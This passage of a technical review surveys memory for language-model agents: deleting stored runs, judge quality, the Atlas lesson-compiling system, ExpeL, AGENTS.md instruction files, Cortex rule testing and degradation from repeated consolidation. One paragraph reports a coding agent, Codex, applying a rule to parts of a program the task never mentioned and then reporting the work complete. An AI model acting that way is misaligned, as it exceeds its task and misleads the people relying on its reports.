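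Another rule looks at how well the agent did on the tasks for which it retrieved the record. Let Φ be the judge's score for one of those tasks, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The harness deletes the record if

*f*(*t*) > *n* and (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_*f*(*t*)) / *f*(*t*) ≤ β

The condition on *n* keeps the harness from deleting a record after only one or two unlucky tasks. For the hospital agent, *n* was 5, and β was 0.7 when the judge had the true answers.

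Suppose the harness had retrieved the faulty pneumonia run 10 times by task 400 and 16 times by task 600, and the agent got 4 of those 16 tasks right. The rule based on use keeps the record because it was retrieved 16 − 10 = 6 times between tasks 400 and 600, but the rule based on usefulness deletes it because the agent's success rate with it was only 4/16 = 0.25. Suppose also that a good run about a rare blood test was retrieved three times before task 400 and not since. The rule based on use deletes it because it was retrieved 3 − 3 = 0 times in the same period, while the rule based on usefulness keeps it because three retrievals are too few to judge.

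The researchers also combined the two rules, but the printed formula for the combination seems to be wrong. It multiplies the two conditions, each of which equals 1 if the record should go and 0 if it should stay. The harness would therefore delete a record only if both conditions were met, and it would keep both the pneumonia run and the blood test run. This should leave a larger store than either rule alone, but the combined stores were the smallest in all six comparisons. The hospital agent with the reliable judge, for instance, ended with 302 records under the rule based on use, 784 under the one based on usefulness, and 248 under the combination. Ida gives the combined rule as "periodic or history", meaning that either condition is enough to delete a record, which fits these numbers. The multiplication would be right if 1 meant "keep" and 0 meant "delete".

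The next table shows the results of the 2025 version, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Judge and deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Language model, by use | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Language model, by usefulness | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
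| Language model, combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |
| True answers, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| True answers, by use | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| True answers, by usefulness | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| True answers, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Most of what these agents saved was never needed again. Deleting unused records removed between 60 and 85 percent of each store and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, except in the published version, where the intrusion agent's score fell by 4.6 points.

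Deleting by usefulness helped all three agents when the judge knew the true answers, but the measure of usefulness is crude. Each task's result counts for or against all four of the hospital agent's examples, and a good record that comes up mainly for hard tasks will look useless. The threshold of 0.7 was also far above the agent's overall success rate of about 39 percent, so a typical record would have been deleted once the agent had used it often enough. WikiTrace, described in a later section, counts the tasks a lesson helped separately from those it harmed.

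Xiong and colleagues also tested two harder conditions. In the first, they limited the hospital agent's store to 100 records, its original size, and deleted the least useful ones when it overflowed. The agent still did better than with its starting examples. In the second, they sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, so that the kind of task changed abruptly. Performance stayed close to its level with the tasks in mixed order. This change was milder than the one in the TEPA experiment, where the right answers reversed.

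### How good the judge has to be

With the language model as judge, deleting runs by usefulness lowered the intrusion agent's score from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. The judge was given only the traffic measurements and the agent's answer, so checking the answer was about as hard as the original task. When the judge was wrong, it could delete good examples and keep bad ones. The store also ended up larger than without deletion, so the judge must have approved more runs even though fewer were correct.

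The published version tests better judges. Ida reproduces the scores:

| Rule for adding | Hidden function | Hospital records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Everything | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Approved by GPT-4o-mini | 63.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Approved by GPT-4.1-mini | 65.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| Approved by GPT-4.1-mini after training | 67.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
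| Matches the true answer | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

For the hidden-function agent, the researchers knew the exact answers, so they simulated judges instead of using real language models. The most careless judge accepted any prediction within 1.6 of the truth, and better ones used limits of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, the last of which was also the definition of success. Each tightening of the limit raised the score. Because nothing else changed, this is probably the paper's cleanest evidence that errors in the store cause the decline. With a limit of 1.2, adding runs was still no better than adding nothing, which shows how strict a judge may have to be.

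A somewhat stronger model wasn't always a better judge. GPT-4.1-mini did worse than GPT-4o-mini on intrusion detection until the researchers trained it on 300 runs labelled right or wrong. It then beat both untrained judges on all three practical tasks. The intrusion agent's scores rose between versions, from 63.3 to 85.4 percent under the strictest rule, so comparisons are safer within one version than across versions.

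The strictest rule is meant to represent a careful human judge, but the researchers simulated that judge by looking up the true answer to every task. To get the same results, a hospital would need somebody to check about 2,350 answers without making mistakes. For the driving agent, somebody would have to know how a person would have driven in the same situation. The scores under this rule are therefore closer to what a nearly perfect judge could achieve than to what a company should expect.

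According to the abstract, the results of later tasks can serve as "free quality labels" for stored records. These labels take no extra work only if something already checks those results. A coding agent can check its results more easily than most agents because it can run the tests, although the invoice test from the first section could still pass for a reason unrelated to the agent's change. An intrusion agent may have to wait for an investigation to find out what the attack was. Labelling 300 runs and training a judge on them is a compromise, but Ida doubts that this takes little work when each new kind of task needs its own 300 labelled runs, especially where correct answers are hard to define. A related problem affects the checks that Atlas, the subject of the next section, applies to general lessons.

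The paper's tables show larger gains from saving only correct runs than the 10-point average reported in its original abstract. The research institute Harvard D3 repeats the 10-point figure as the gain from strict filtering before storage, but the published version's abstract omits it. On hospital records, saving only correct runs scored 25.8 points higher than saving everything and 22.0 points higher than adding nothing. On driving, the gains were 18.5 and 10.4 points, and only the 10.4 is close to the reported average.

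### Tests on newer models

Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found much the same pattern, but those models are also old now. The closest tests on newer models address slightly different questions.

*Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models tasks they could do only with experience from an earlier task, and made some of that experience out of date. The experience took four forms: the earlier conversation, a file of notes, the three notes that best matched the request, and the file of notes plus a script the agent had written. In every form, valid experience made the tasks possible, but much of the benefit disappeared when the experience was out of date. The more often agents had used a tool, the more they relied on their experience. So the tendency to follow past experience isn't limited to GPT-4o-mini or to agents that store whole runs.

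Even good memories can make some strong models perform worse. *REM* (2026) tested five models on repairing software, with and without a document of guidance from memory. The three weaker models, which solved at most 31.3 percent of the problems unaided, gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points. The two strongest lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points under every form of memory tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 percent in one of them. An ideal document produced the same pattern, which suggests that poor retrieval wasn't the cause. *REM* attributes the losses to the document displacing the reasoning of a model that would have found the fault by itself. Most of these results come from a single run per model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

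If that holds up, a judge needs to check more than whether a run was correct, because even a correct run can make a strong agent worse. But memory doesn't always hurt newer models. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested a limited-size store that drops the lowest-scoring records, based on features such as past success, age and usefulness to later tasks. GPT-5-mini did better with a memory than without one in both repetitions of the experiment in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

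Deletion becomes harder once an agent also keeps rules and summaries drawn from its runs. Removing the faulty pneumonia run leaves in place a rule to count admissions, and new runs that follow the rule can lead the agent to write it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. As a remedy, they have the agent keep only its runs and their outcomes, and write new guidance from them for each task. Of the designs they compared across several benchmarks and models, this one had the highest overall success on unseen tasks and used the fewest model calls on average.

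## Turning checked lessons into standing instructions: the Atlas system

Rhodes and Kang's system, Atlas, keeps its lessons from one task to the next, unlike Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's design. Atlas draws short rules from experience, checks each one, and writes those that pass into the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt). Rhodes and Kang call this "compiling" experience, by analogy with a compiler in programming, which translates a program once, in advance, so that the computer can run it directly.

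### From a wrong answer to a new instruction

Atlas has four layers that together record what the agent did on a task, extract short facts from its failures and successes, check those facts, and rewrite the prompt to include the ones that pass.

One of Rhodes and Kang's examples comes from contract review. Legal experts have marked the passages for each type of clause in CUAD, a public set of contracts, and the agent has to copy out the right passage. A governing-law clause names the state or country whose law applies to the contract. Suppose one sentence says that New York law applies, and the next names the courts that will hear disputes. The expert marked only the first sentence, but the agent copies both.

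Atlas compares the two answers and can draw two kinds of statement from the difference. A boundary rule specifies where the passage ends, in this case by instructing the agent to copy the sentence that names the governing law and stop there. A guard fact helps prevent the particular mistake, here by stating that a sentence about courts isn't part of the governing-law clause. If both pass the checks, Atlas adds them to the prompt as sub-points under the existing instruction about governing law.

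The rule states which detail mattered, while a model given a stored copy of the whole run, like those that Xiong and colleagues' agents imitated, would have to work that out itself. The rule also covers contracts with quite different wording, which a similarity search might not connect with this one.

### The promotion gate and the confidence score

A candidate fact must pass three checks, which Rhodes and Kang call a promotion gate. Atlas first compares the fact's embedding with those of the facts it already holds, and treats the fact as a duplicate if its similarity to any of them is 0.92 or more. Then a language model evaluates the fact. Finally, the fact must share at least two keywords with its source, which should catch statements that the model has invented.

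A false lesson can pass all three checks. After Monday's failed attempts at the invoice test, a model might conclude that the date function miscalculates due dates. The real cause was the time zone, but the false lesson shares the words "date", "function" and "due" with the log. Nothing in the store duplicates it, and a second model that read the same log might well agree with it. The duplicate check could also reject a good lesson. Embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation, so a correction might look like a copy of the error it should replace. None of the checks involves running the agent with the new rule to see whether it performs better.

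Atlas also gives each fact a confidence score, which starts at 0.5. One confirmation raises the score to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.955. A contradiction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.665. If *c* is the old score and *c*′ the new one, these numbers fit two formulas:

*c*′ = *c* + 0.7(1 − *c*) after a confirmation

*c*′ = 0.7*c* after a contradiction

Each confirmation raises the score by 70 percent of its distance from 1, and each contradiction lowers the score by 30 percent, so recent evidence counts most. After twenty confirmations in a row, a fact's score is almost exactly 1, but three contradictions then lower it to 0.34. This should help when the right answers change, as they did in the TEPA experiment.

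The score is not the probability that a fact is true. If confirmations and contradictions alternate, it eventually moves between about 0.89 and 0.62. A fact that is right half the time would then always score higher than a new fact with no evidence either way.

The score also depends on what counts as a confirmation. As in the faulty pneumonia run, an agent that follows a wrong rule can produce results that seem to further support it, unless something outside the agent checks them. In their experiments, Rhodes and Kang checked the results against the experts' answers.

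### Two ancestors from 2023

Written lessons predate Atlas. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short analysis of each failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. The agent kept one to three of these reflections. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent received feedback from the harness on whether its answer exactly matched the right one, and it retried only the questions it had got wrong. When the agent already had the relevant text, reflections raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing it its previous attempt did. In ALFWorld, it completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of retries. But the agent did not carry its reflections over to other tasks.

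ExpeL (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one task to another. An agent practises on training tasks, then GPT-4 compares its failures with its successes and writes general insights. Each insight starts with a count of two. As GPT-4 processes further runs, it can vote an insight up, vote it down or edit it, and the harness removes any insight whose count reaches zero. On a new task, the agent's instructions include the whole list of insights, along with the most similar successful runs as worked examples.

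ExpeL already put its full list of lessons into the instructions for every task and had a way to drop bad ones. Rhodes and Kang present rewriting the instructions as an alternative to inserting memories into the prompt, but Atlas differs from ExpeL in narrower ways, by attaching each rule to the instruction that the rule refines, comparing each fact with its source, and omitting the worked examples.

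ExpeL removes an insight with 20 votes in its favour only after 22 votes against it, whereas Atlas sharply lowers a well-supported fact's score after two or three contradictions. An insight that is right half the time will probably reach a score of zero in ExpeL at some point and be removed, while its score in Atlas stays fairly high.

One of ExpeL's smaller experiments supports checking lessons before keeping them. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 28 percent of questions correctly without ExpeL and 39 percent with it. When Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the agent's own reflections to draw insights from, the score fell to 29 percent. They suspect that some reflections contained invented claims, which made the insights misleading.

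### Automatic prompt search

Developers can also use software to improve a prompt by trial and error. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), of the software company JetBrains, describe two such methods, GEPA and SkillOpt, in *Skill Issue*. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one, runs the agent with it on a few tasks, and gives the results to a strong language model, which rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on those tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set of tasks. SkillOpt makes a limited number of edits to a single document, keeps the new version only if it scores higher on separate tasks, and records rejected edits to avoid repeating them.

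These methods judge a whole prompt by how well the agent performs with it, whereas Atlas judges each lesson by its wording, source and supporting evidence. Atlas's approach makes it easier to explain why a line is in the prompt and much less work to add one, but it doesn't ensure that the line helps the agent.

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method in between. An ordinary coding agent receives the original prompt and a file of past runs, decides how to analyse them, and writes an improved prompt without any further trials. Like Atlas, the method works from existing experience.

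The effect of a prompt is hard to measure. Kozyrev and colleagues used GEPA and SkillOpt to write instruction files for three software projects, then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without them on 69 tasks that neither method had used. The agent solved 43 tasks with an empty file, 51 with GEPA's files and 44 with SkillOpt's. On a score that also counted partial success and efficiency, GEPA's files gained 4.9 points on average and SkillOpt's gained 0.1. None of these differences was large enough to rule out the agent's normal variation between runs as the cause, and the work cost about $2,000.

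An earlier version of the setup took its tasks from several months of a project's history. The resulting files described parts of the code that had since moved or disappeared, so the agent failed when it followed their advice.

### What Atlas gained

Rhodes and Kang tested Atlas on contracts and on HotpotQA. On contracts they scored each answer by its F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's words that belong in the answer, with recall, the share of the expert's words that the agent found:

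F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expert marked 20 words and the agent copied those 20 plus 30 more, recall is 1, precision is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. A boundary rule that made the agent stop in the right place would raise F1 to 1.

Adding Atlas's rules to GPT-4o's prompt raised its F1 on contracts from 61.9 to 70.5. Precision rose more, by 12.5 points, so the rules seem to have worked mainly by making the agent copy less.

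On HotpotQA, the agent has to give an answer and identify the sentences that support it. The benchmark's joint F1 multiplies the answer's precision by the precision of the supporting sentences, does the same for recall, and combines the two products using the formula above, so a perfect answer with poorly chosen supporting sentences gets a low score. GPT-4o's joint F1 rose from 48.64 to 51.80.

Rhodes and Kang then gave the same HotpotQA prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its joint F1 rose by 2.31 points, although Atlas had built the prompt entirely from GPT-4o's errors. They conclude that the lessons describe the task and aren't specific to one model. That seems reasonable, but part of what both models learned may have been HotpotQA's marking conventions, such as how short an answer should be or which sentences count as support. A law firm might want this kind of lesson because it has its own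 conventions about what to extract, but the lesson wouldn't make the agent better at law.

### Labels, longer prompts and single runs

In these experiments, Atlas learned by comparing the agent's answers with gold labels, the correct answers that people had supplied in advance, although Rhodes and Kang say in their conclusion that it needs no labelled data. Without those labels, it would not have detected that the governing-law passage was too long. A firm could perhaps get similar information from the corrections lawyers make in their normal work, which would be cheaper than labelling a dataset, but those corrections are labels too. Xiong and colleagues found that an agent that saved the runs a mediocre judge approved could do worse than one that saved nothing. Rhodes and Kang's results don't show how Atlas would perform with such a judge.

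The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from what Atlas had learned and how much from having more instructions of any kind, because the rewritten prompt is longer and more detailed than the original. Comparing it with an equally long prompt of generic advice would have helped to separate the two.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, gave a coding agent rule files and tested it on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Randomly chosen rules raised the success rate by 13.8 points, exactly as much as rules chosen by experts. Without the random rules for comparison, the experts' choices would have looked very effective. The size of the gain won't carry over to ordinary work, because the tasks were selected for showing differences.

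One of Rhodes and Kang's comparisons is evidence that the gains don't come from prompt length alone. In a test of several variants, a prompt with four clean facts gained 6.7 points, while a prompt with 20 noisy ones gained only 1.0. This is also their best evidence for a strict gate. But the two prompts differ in both the number and the quality of their facts, so it isn't clear which mattered, and they ran each variant only once.

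The same tests are the basis for the paper's "training signal constraint", the claim that the prompt "learns exactly what it is taught, and nothing more". One variant learned only from errors in the answers to HotpotQA questions, not from errors in the choice of supporting sentences. According to the paper's text, this variant got worse at identifying sources, but the paper's table shows that it improved by 2.35 points. Improvement at something the prompt wasn't taught doesn't fit the strict version of the claim. The weaker claim that the choice of errors affects what the prompt learns is still plausible, but with a single run per variant, a gain or loss of this size wouldn't settle much.

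Rhodes and Kang tested their own company's system on two models that are now old. Their results are fair evidence that specific rules from known errors can improve extraction and question answering. The results don't show that the promotion gate is the reason, because they didn't test a version of Atlas that keeps the same lessons without checking them.

### Instructions compared with retrieved runs

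Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared written lessons with retrieved experience more directly, by testing ExpeL with each part alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test | No memory | Insights only | Similar past runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28 | 36 | 31 | 39 |
| ALFWorld | 40 | 50 | 55 | 59 |

General lessons helped more with answering questions, where the agent needs a sensible way to search and read. Past runs helped more in the simulated household, where success depends on an exact sequence of actions. The differences between the two are small, and GPT-3.5, which carried out the tasks, is very old, but using both was better than either alone in both settings.

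*Muscle Memory for Agents* (2026) suggests compiling procedures that come up repeatedly and keeping one-off facts in a store that the agent searches, because the meaning of those facts depends on the request. The paper adds that developers can test a compiled procedure before they use it, whereas the effect of a retrieved memory depends on whatever else is in the prompt at the time. Being able to test in advance is probably the strongest argument for standing instructions, but Atlas makes little use of it because its gate doesn't test the finished prompt.

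Agents may be no more likely to follow a rule in their standing instructions than one in the task description. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested whether coding agents would follow a written rule when all six similar pieces of existing code did the opposite. Without guidance, the agents used the new convention in none of 60 attempts. They used it in 38 of 60 with a code example alone and in 59 of 60 with a written rule. In a second experiment, they followed the rule in all 60 attempts when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the project's instruction file. So an agent that sees a clear rule will usually follow it wherever it appears, and the advantage of standing instructions is that the agent is sure to see the rule.

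### Instruction files for coding agents

Most coding agents now read a file of standing instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public software projects have one. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as the agent's "persistent long-term memory". People write most of the text by hand or have an agent generate it from the code, and unlike Atlas's rules, few of these files come from recorded experience. But they are the most widely used form of standing instruction, and in 2026 several researchers tested whether they help.

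*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Developer-written files raised the rate on the second set by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance. The agent-generated files also raised costs by 20 percent or more.

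The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Many files contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview were no quicker to find the code they had to change.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got the opposite result for effort. They had OpenAI's Codex repeat 124 changes from ten projects, none longer than 100 lines. With the file, the median running time was 28.6 percent lower, and the agent wrote 16.6 percent fewer tokens. But they didn't test whether the changes were correct, beyond quickly inspecting 50 of them. A file may save time on changes this small but add work on larger ones.

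*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared giving an agent no context file, a file that was always in the prompt, and a set of files it could choose to open. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs with no file and in 25 of 45 with each of the other two setups. Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 runs with no file, 29 with the permanent file and 27 with the optional files. Each agent was tested on at most 17 tasks, too few to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

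Khatri's inspection of the failures is more informative than the totals. In the near misses, the agents had typically built most of a feature and then made a mistake in its logic, or had chosen the wrong design. No fact about the project would have prevented this. One file did contain a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning always in the prompt, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 23 percent sooner. This result comes from only a handful of tasks. The note about the billing machine's time zone would save time in the same way.

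Kozyrev and colleagues got a similar answer when they asked a maintainer of one of their three projects to read the generated files. The maintainer valued the points that people learn only by working on the project, such as the undocumented fact that adding a new module means changing three separate files. Much of the rest was general good practice that the maintainer thought "the agent should know by itself".

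These results conflict less than they seem to. A rule that contradicts the surrounding code, as in *Precedent or Intent?*, changes the agent's behaviour almost every time, because the agent can't learn the rule any other way. A description of code the agent is about to read adds little.

Instructions can also do damage when an agent applies them too broadly. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents worked with the same file of rules. The scores of three barely changed, but Codex's score on hidden tests fell by about a third. One rule required certain requests to carry a key that lets the server recognise duplicates. Codex applied it to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned, then reported that the work was complete. The rule was worded loosely enough to allow this, and a lesson from a single error can easily have the same fault, because the log of that error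 doesn't show where the lesson stops applying.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, such as one against changing unrelated code, while every rule that hurt by itself was a positive instruction, such as one to follow the project's style. This pattern would favour Atlas's guard facts over some of its other rules, but it can't be a general law, since the agents in *Precedent or Intent?* followed positive instructions without harm, and 238 of 240 runs passed the hidden tests.

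### Testing a rule before keeping it

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) has the kind of gate that Atlas lacks. After a fix in a Claude Code session, Cortex saves the broken code, the request, and a script that checks whether an attempt succeeds. It also records each correction the developer makes. If a correction recurs, Cortex writes one new rule for it, then runs the agent on the saved tasks several times with the rule and several times without. It keeps the rule only if the agent read it, performed better overall with it, and did not get noticeably worse on any single task.

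Repeated runs are necessary because results vary so much. Giampieri measured the same set of instructions twice on the same tasks, and the scores differed by 3.3 points. That is slightly more than the 3.16-point gain on HotpotQA that Rhodes and Kang report for GPT-4o. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but Giampieri's result shows how much scores can differ when nothing has changed.

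Giampieri tested Cortex on a small artificial project with four conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. The rules Cortex kept raised the success rate on new tasks by 55 points but made almost no difference on ordinary bugs, where there was nothing to learn. Most of the gain came from rules that the harness loaded automatically when the agent opened a relevant file. Cortex also wrote guides that the agent could choose to open. The agent opened a guide in none of 198 attempts when the harness listed it at every step, but in 28 of 66 when the harness listed it only for relevant files. This supports Rhodes and Kang's choice of standing instructions, because an agent may never read a lesson that it has to choose to open. However, loading a rule only for relevant files uses less context than a standing instruction.

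The benefit depended heavily on the model. One set of rules raised Haiku's success rate by 66.7 points. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, already followed most of the conventions, and the same rules raised its success rate by only 5.6 points. Cortex also has a command that tests old rules by removing them, and after the change of model it marked two of the four items in that set as unnecessary. Atlas's prompt kept some of its value when Rhodes and Kang moved it from GPT-4o to Claude, but its rules might need a similar check with each new model.

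Cortex's gate is not yet proven against harmful rules. Giampieri tested it with five harmful items and 20 useless ones, and Cortex kept none. However, the agent never opened the useless ones or two of the harmful ones. The other three harmful rules loaded, but on tasks that the agent mostly failed anyway, where further harm was hard to see. Cortex also kept only two of four rules that Giampieri knew to be good. On a real open-source project, the developer corrected the agent so rarely that Cortex found nothing to learn.

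Measurement also costs money. Each attempt at one of Kozyrev and colleagues' tasks cost 84 cents on average, so testing a new rule on ten tasks, with three runs of each task with the rule and three without, would cost about $50. That is cheap for a rule the agent will read thousands of times, but probably too much to spend on every small lesson from a day's work.

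## Rewriting lessons again and again: how useful memories become faulty

A lesson that passes a test when it is new can still become faulty later, because most systems that write lessons also rewrite them. As new runs come in, a language model merges similar lessons, rewords them and drops any that look redundant. This process, called consolidation, is meant to turn many particular experiences into a few general rules. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026, later revised) found that a memory often improves at first and then gets worse as a model keeps consolidating it, sometimes until the agent would do better with no memory.

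### Agent Workflow Memory and ACE

Two of the methods they tested show what consolidation is supposed to achieve. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick out routines that recur in an agent's successful runs on websites. For example, the model extracts a product-search routine from an order for dry cat food and replaces "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. Later routines build on earlier ones, so "find a place by its name" becomes the first part of "get the zip code of a place". With these routines in its prompt, GPT-4 completed 35.5 percent of the 812 website tasks in WebArena, compared with 23.5 percent for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written routines.

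The other method, ACE, is a response to a failure that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call context collapse. They found it while testing Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites its entire document of advice after every task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as email, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, lower than the 63.7 percent the agent managed with no advice.

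ACE stores its advice as a list of separate items and never rewrites the whole list. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. The model attempts the task in one call, draws lessons from the attempt in a second, and turns them into new items in a third. Ordinary code then adds these items to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no single update can wipe out everything. On agent tasks, ACE beat competing methods by an average of 10.6 percent.

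### Good experience, three schedules

A memory can be faulty because of the runs it came from, as happened with Xiong and colleagues' agents. In their cleanest tests, Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by using only successful runs or by giving the model correct solutions to learn from. They also put the entire memory in the prompt, so search errors couldn't affect the results. They varied the schedule on which a model turned the runs into lessons.

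- All at once. The model sees the whole collection of runs and writes the lessons in one pass.
- By task type. The model does the same for each type of task separately, and the researchers join the results.
- In a stream. The model sees a few runs at a time and updates its existing lessons after each batch, as a working agent would.

The researchers used existing benchmarks and also built their own, ARC-AGI Stream. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. A puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing objects, such as the largest object or the objects inside a frame, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring them. Because the researchers know which rule each puzzle uses, they can see when a lesson mixes up two rules.

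### How much the agents lost

On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent with Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 when its workflows came from 8 examples, but 0.20 when they came from 128, the same as with no memory. In ALFWorld, consolidating runs as they streamed in gave results 17 to 38 points lower than consolidating the same runs all at once.

The most quoted result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers had it consolidate correct solutions to these puzzles into lessons, then retested it on the puzzles. It solved 18 after writing the lessons in one pass, but only 10, or about 53 percent, after going through the set ten times and updating the lessons after each puzzle. The paper's abstract and Zhang's web page of the same title both say that the model "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the body of the paper gives roughly that figure as the share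 it solved.

The gap between the schedules was much smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, with one pass at 70.0 percent and the stream at 55.8 percent. One-pass consolidation no longer looks harmless, but some of the drop from 100 percent is probably unrelated to memory. The researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time.

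A larger set of 33 puzzles gives an idea of how much this matters. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of them at least half the time and averaged 58.5 percent over ten runs. If the 33 include the original 19, the other 14 averaged at least 50 percent, so the 19 averaged at most about 65 percent ((33 × 58.5 − 14 × 50) / 19). In that case, 100 percent was too high a starting point.

The larger set still provides good evidence of harm. With memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.1 percent after one pass through the stream and 38.5 percent after ten. The puzzles were the same, and only the amount of rewriting had changed. After the tenth pass, GPT-5.4 failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. A model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so bad luck can't explain this.

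Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memory. Each ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and could inspect, revise or delete any note. The table gives the percentage of 50 test puzzles they solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
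| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined, but GPT-5.5's improvement amounts to one puzzle. Scores on 50 puzzles vary by chance, so the last score will usually be lower than the best one even without a real decline. The losses of 22 points are harder to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory, although the paper's caption says that every model fell to or below its own no-memory score.

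The length of the prompt doesn't explain the decline. Padding the prompt with unsolved puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.2.

### Past runs as a baseline

If consolidation helps, an agent should do better with the lessons than with the runs they came from. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the past runs directly, as worked examples. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed, averaged over four repeats.

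| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All past runs | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| 16 past runs | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

Even 16 runs did slightly better than any of the three methods that wrote lessons. A model had summarised each run to save space, so the comparison is between summaries of single runs and lessons that combine several runs.

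Past runs are a strong baseline, but on other benchmarks, lessons that summarize what the runs have in common sometimes led to higher scores. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 percent with ACE and at most 70 percent with past runs. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 59 with Agent Workflow Memory and 53 with the full set of runs, although it reached 63 with a selection of 32 runs.

### How a lesson goes wrong

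Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error, one of which is grouping cases that don't belong together. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, one memory contained a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, delete the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle required deleting every object of a certain colour. GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without memory but none with the entry in its prompt, because it looked for a frame and found nothing to keep inside it.

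Another error is to drop the condition under which a lesson holds. Suppose the billing agent's memory contains the note "If the test machine's clock is in a different time zone from the one the invoice test expects, set the time zone first." After a few more runs, the model merges this with a similar note and shortens it to "Set the time zone before running date tests." A later rewrite turns that into "When a date test fails, correct the time zone." Then a date test fails because the code handles leap years wrongly, and the agent spends its time trying to fix the time zone. Each rewrite seemed harmless, but together they removed the only part of the note from which the agent could have seen that it didn't apply.

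Notes also became too general in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. One note recommended a lighter, fire or oven for tasks that change the state of a substance, even though some of those tasks involve freezing. Over a sequence of 15 tasks, a memory that combined lessons from every task so far accumulated overgeneral notes about five times as fast as memories built from one task at a time. A model labelled which notes were overgeneral.

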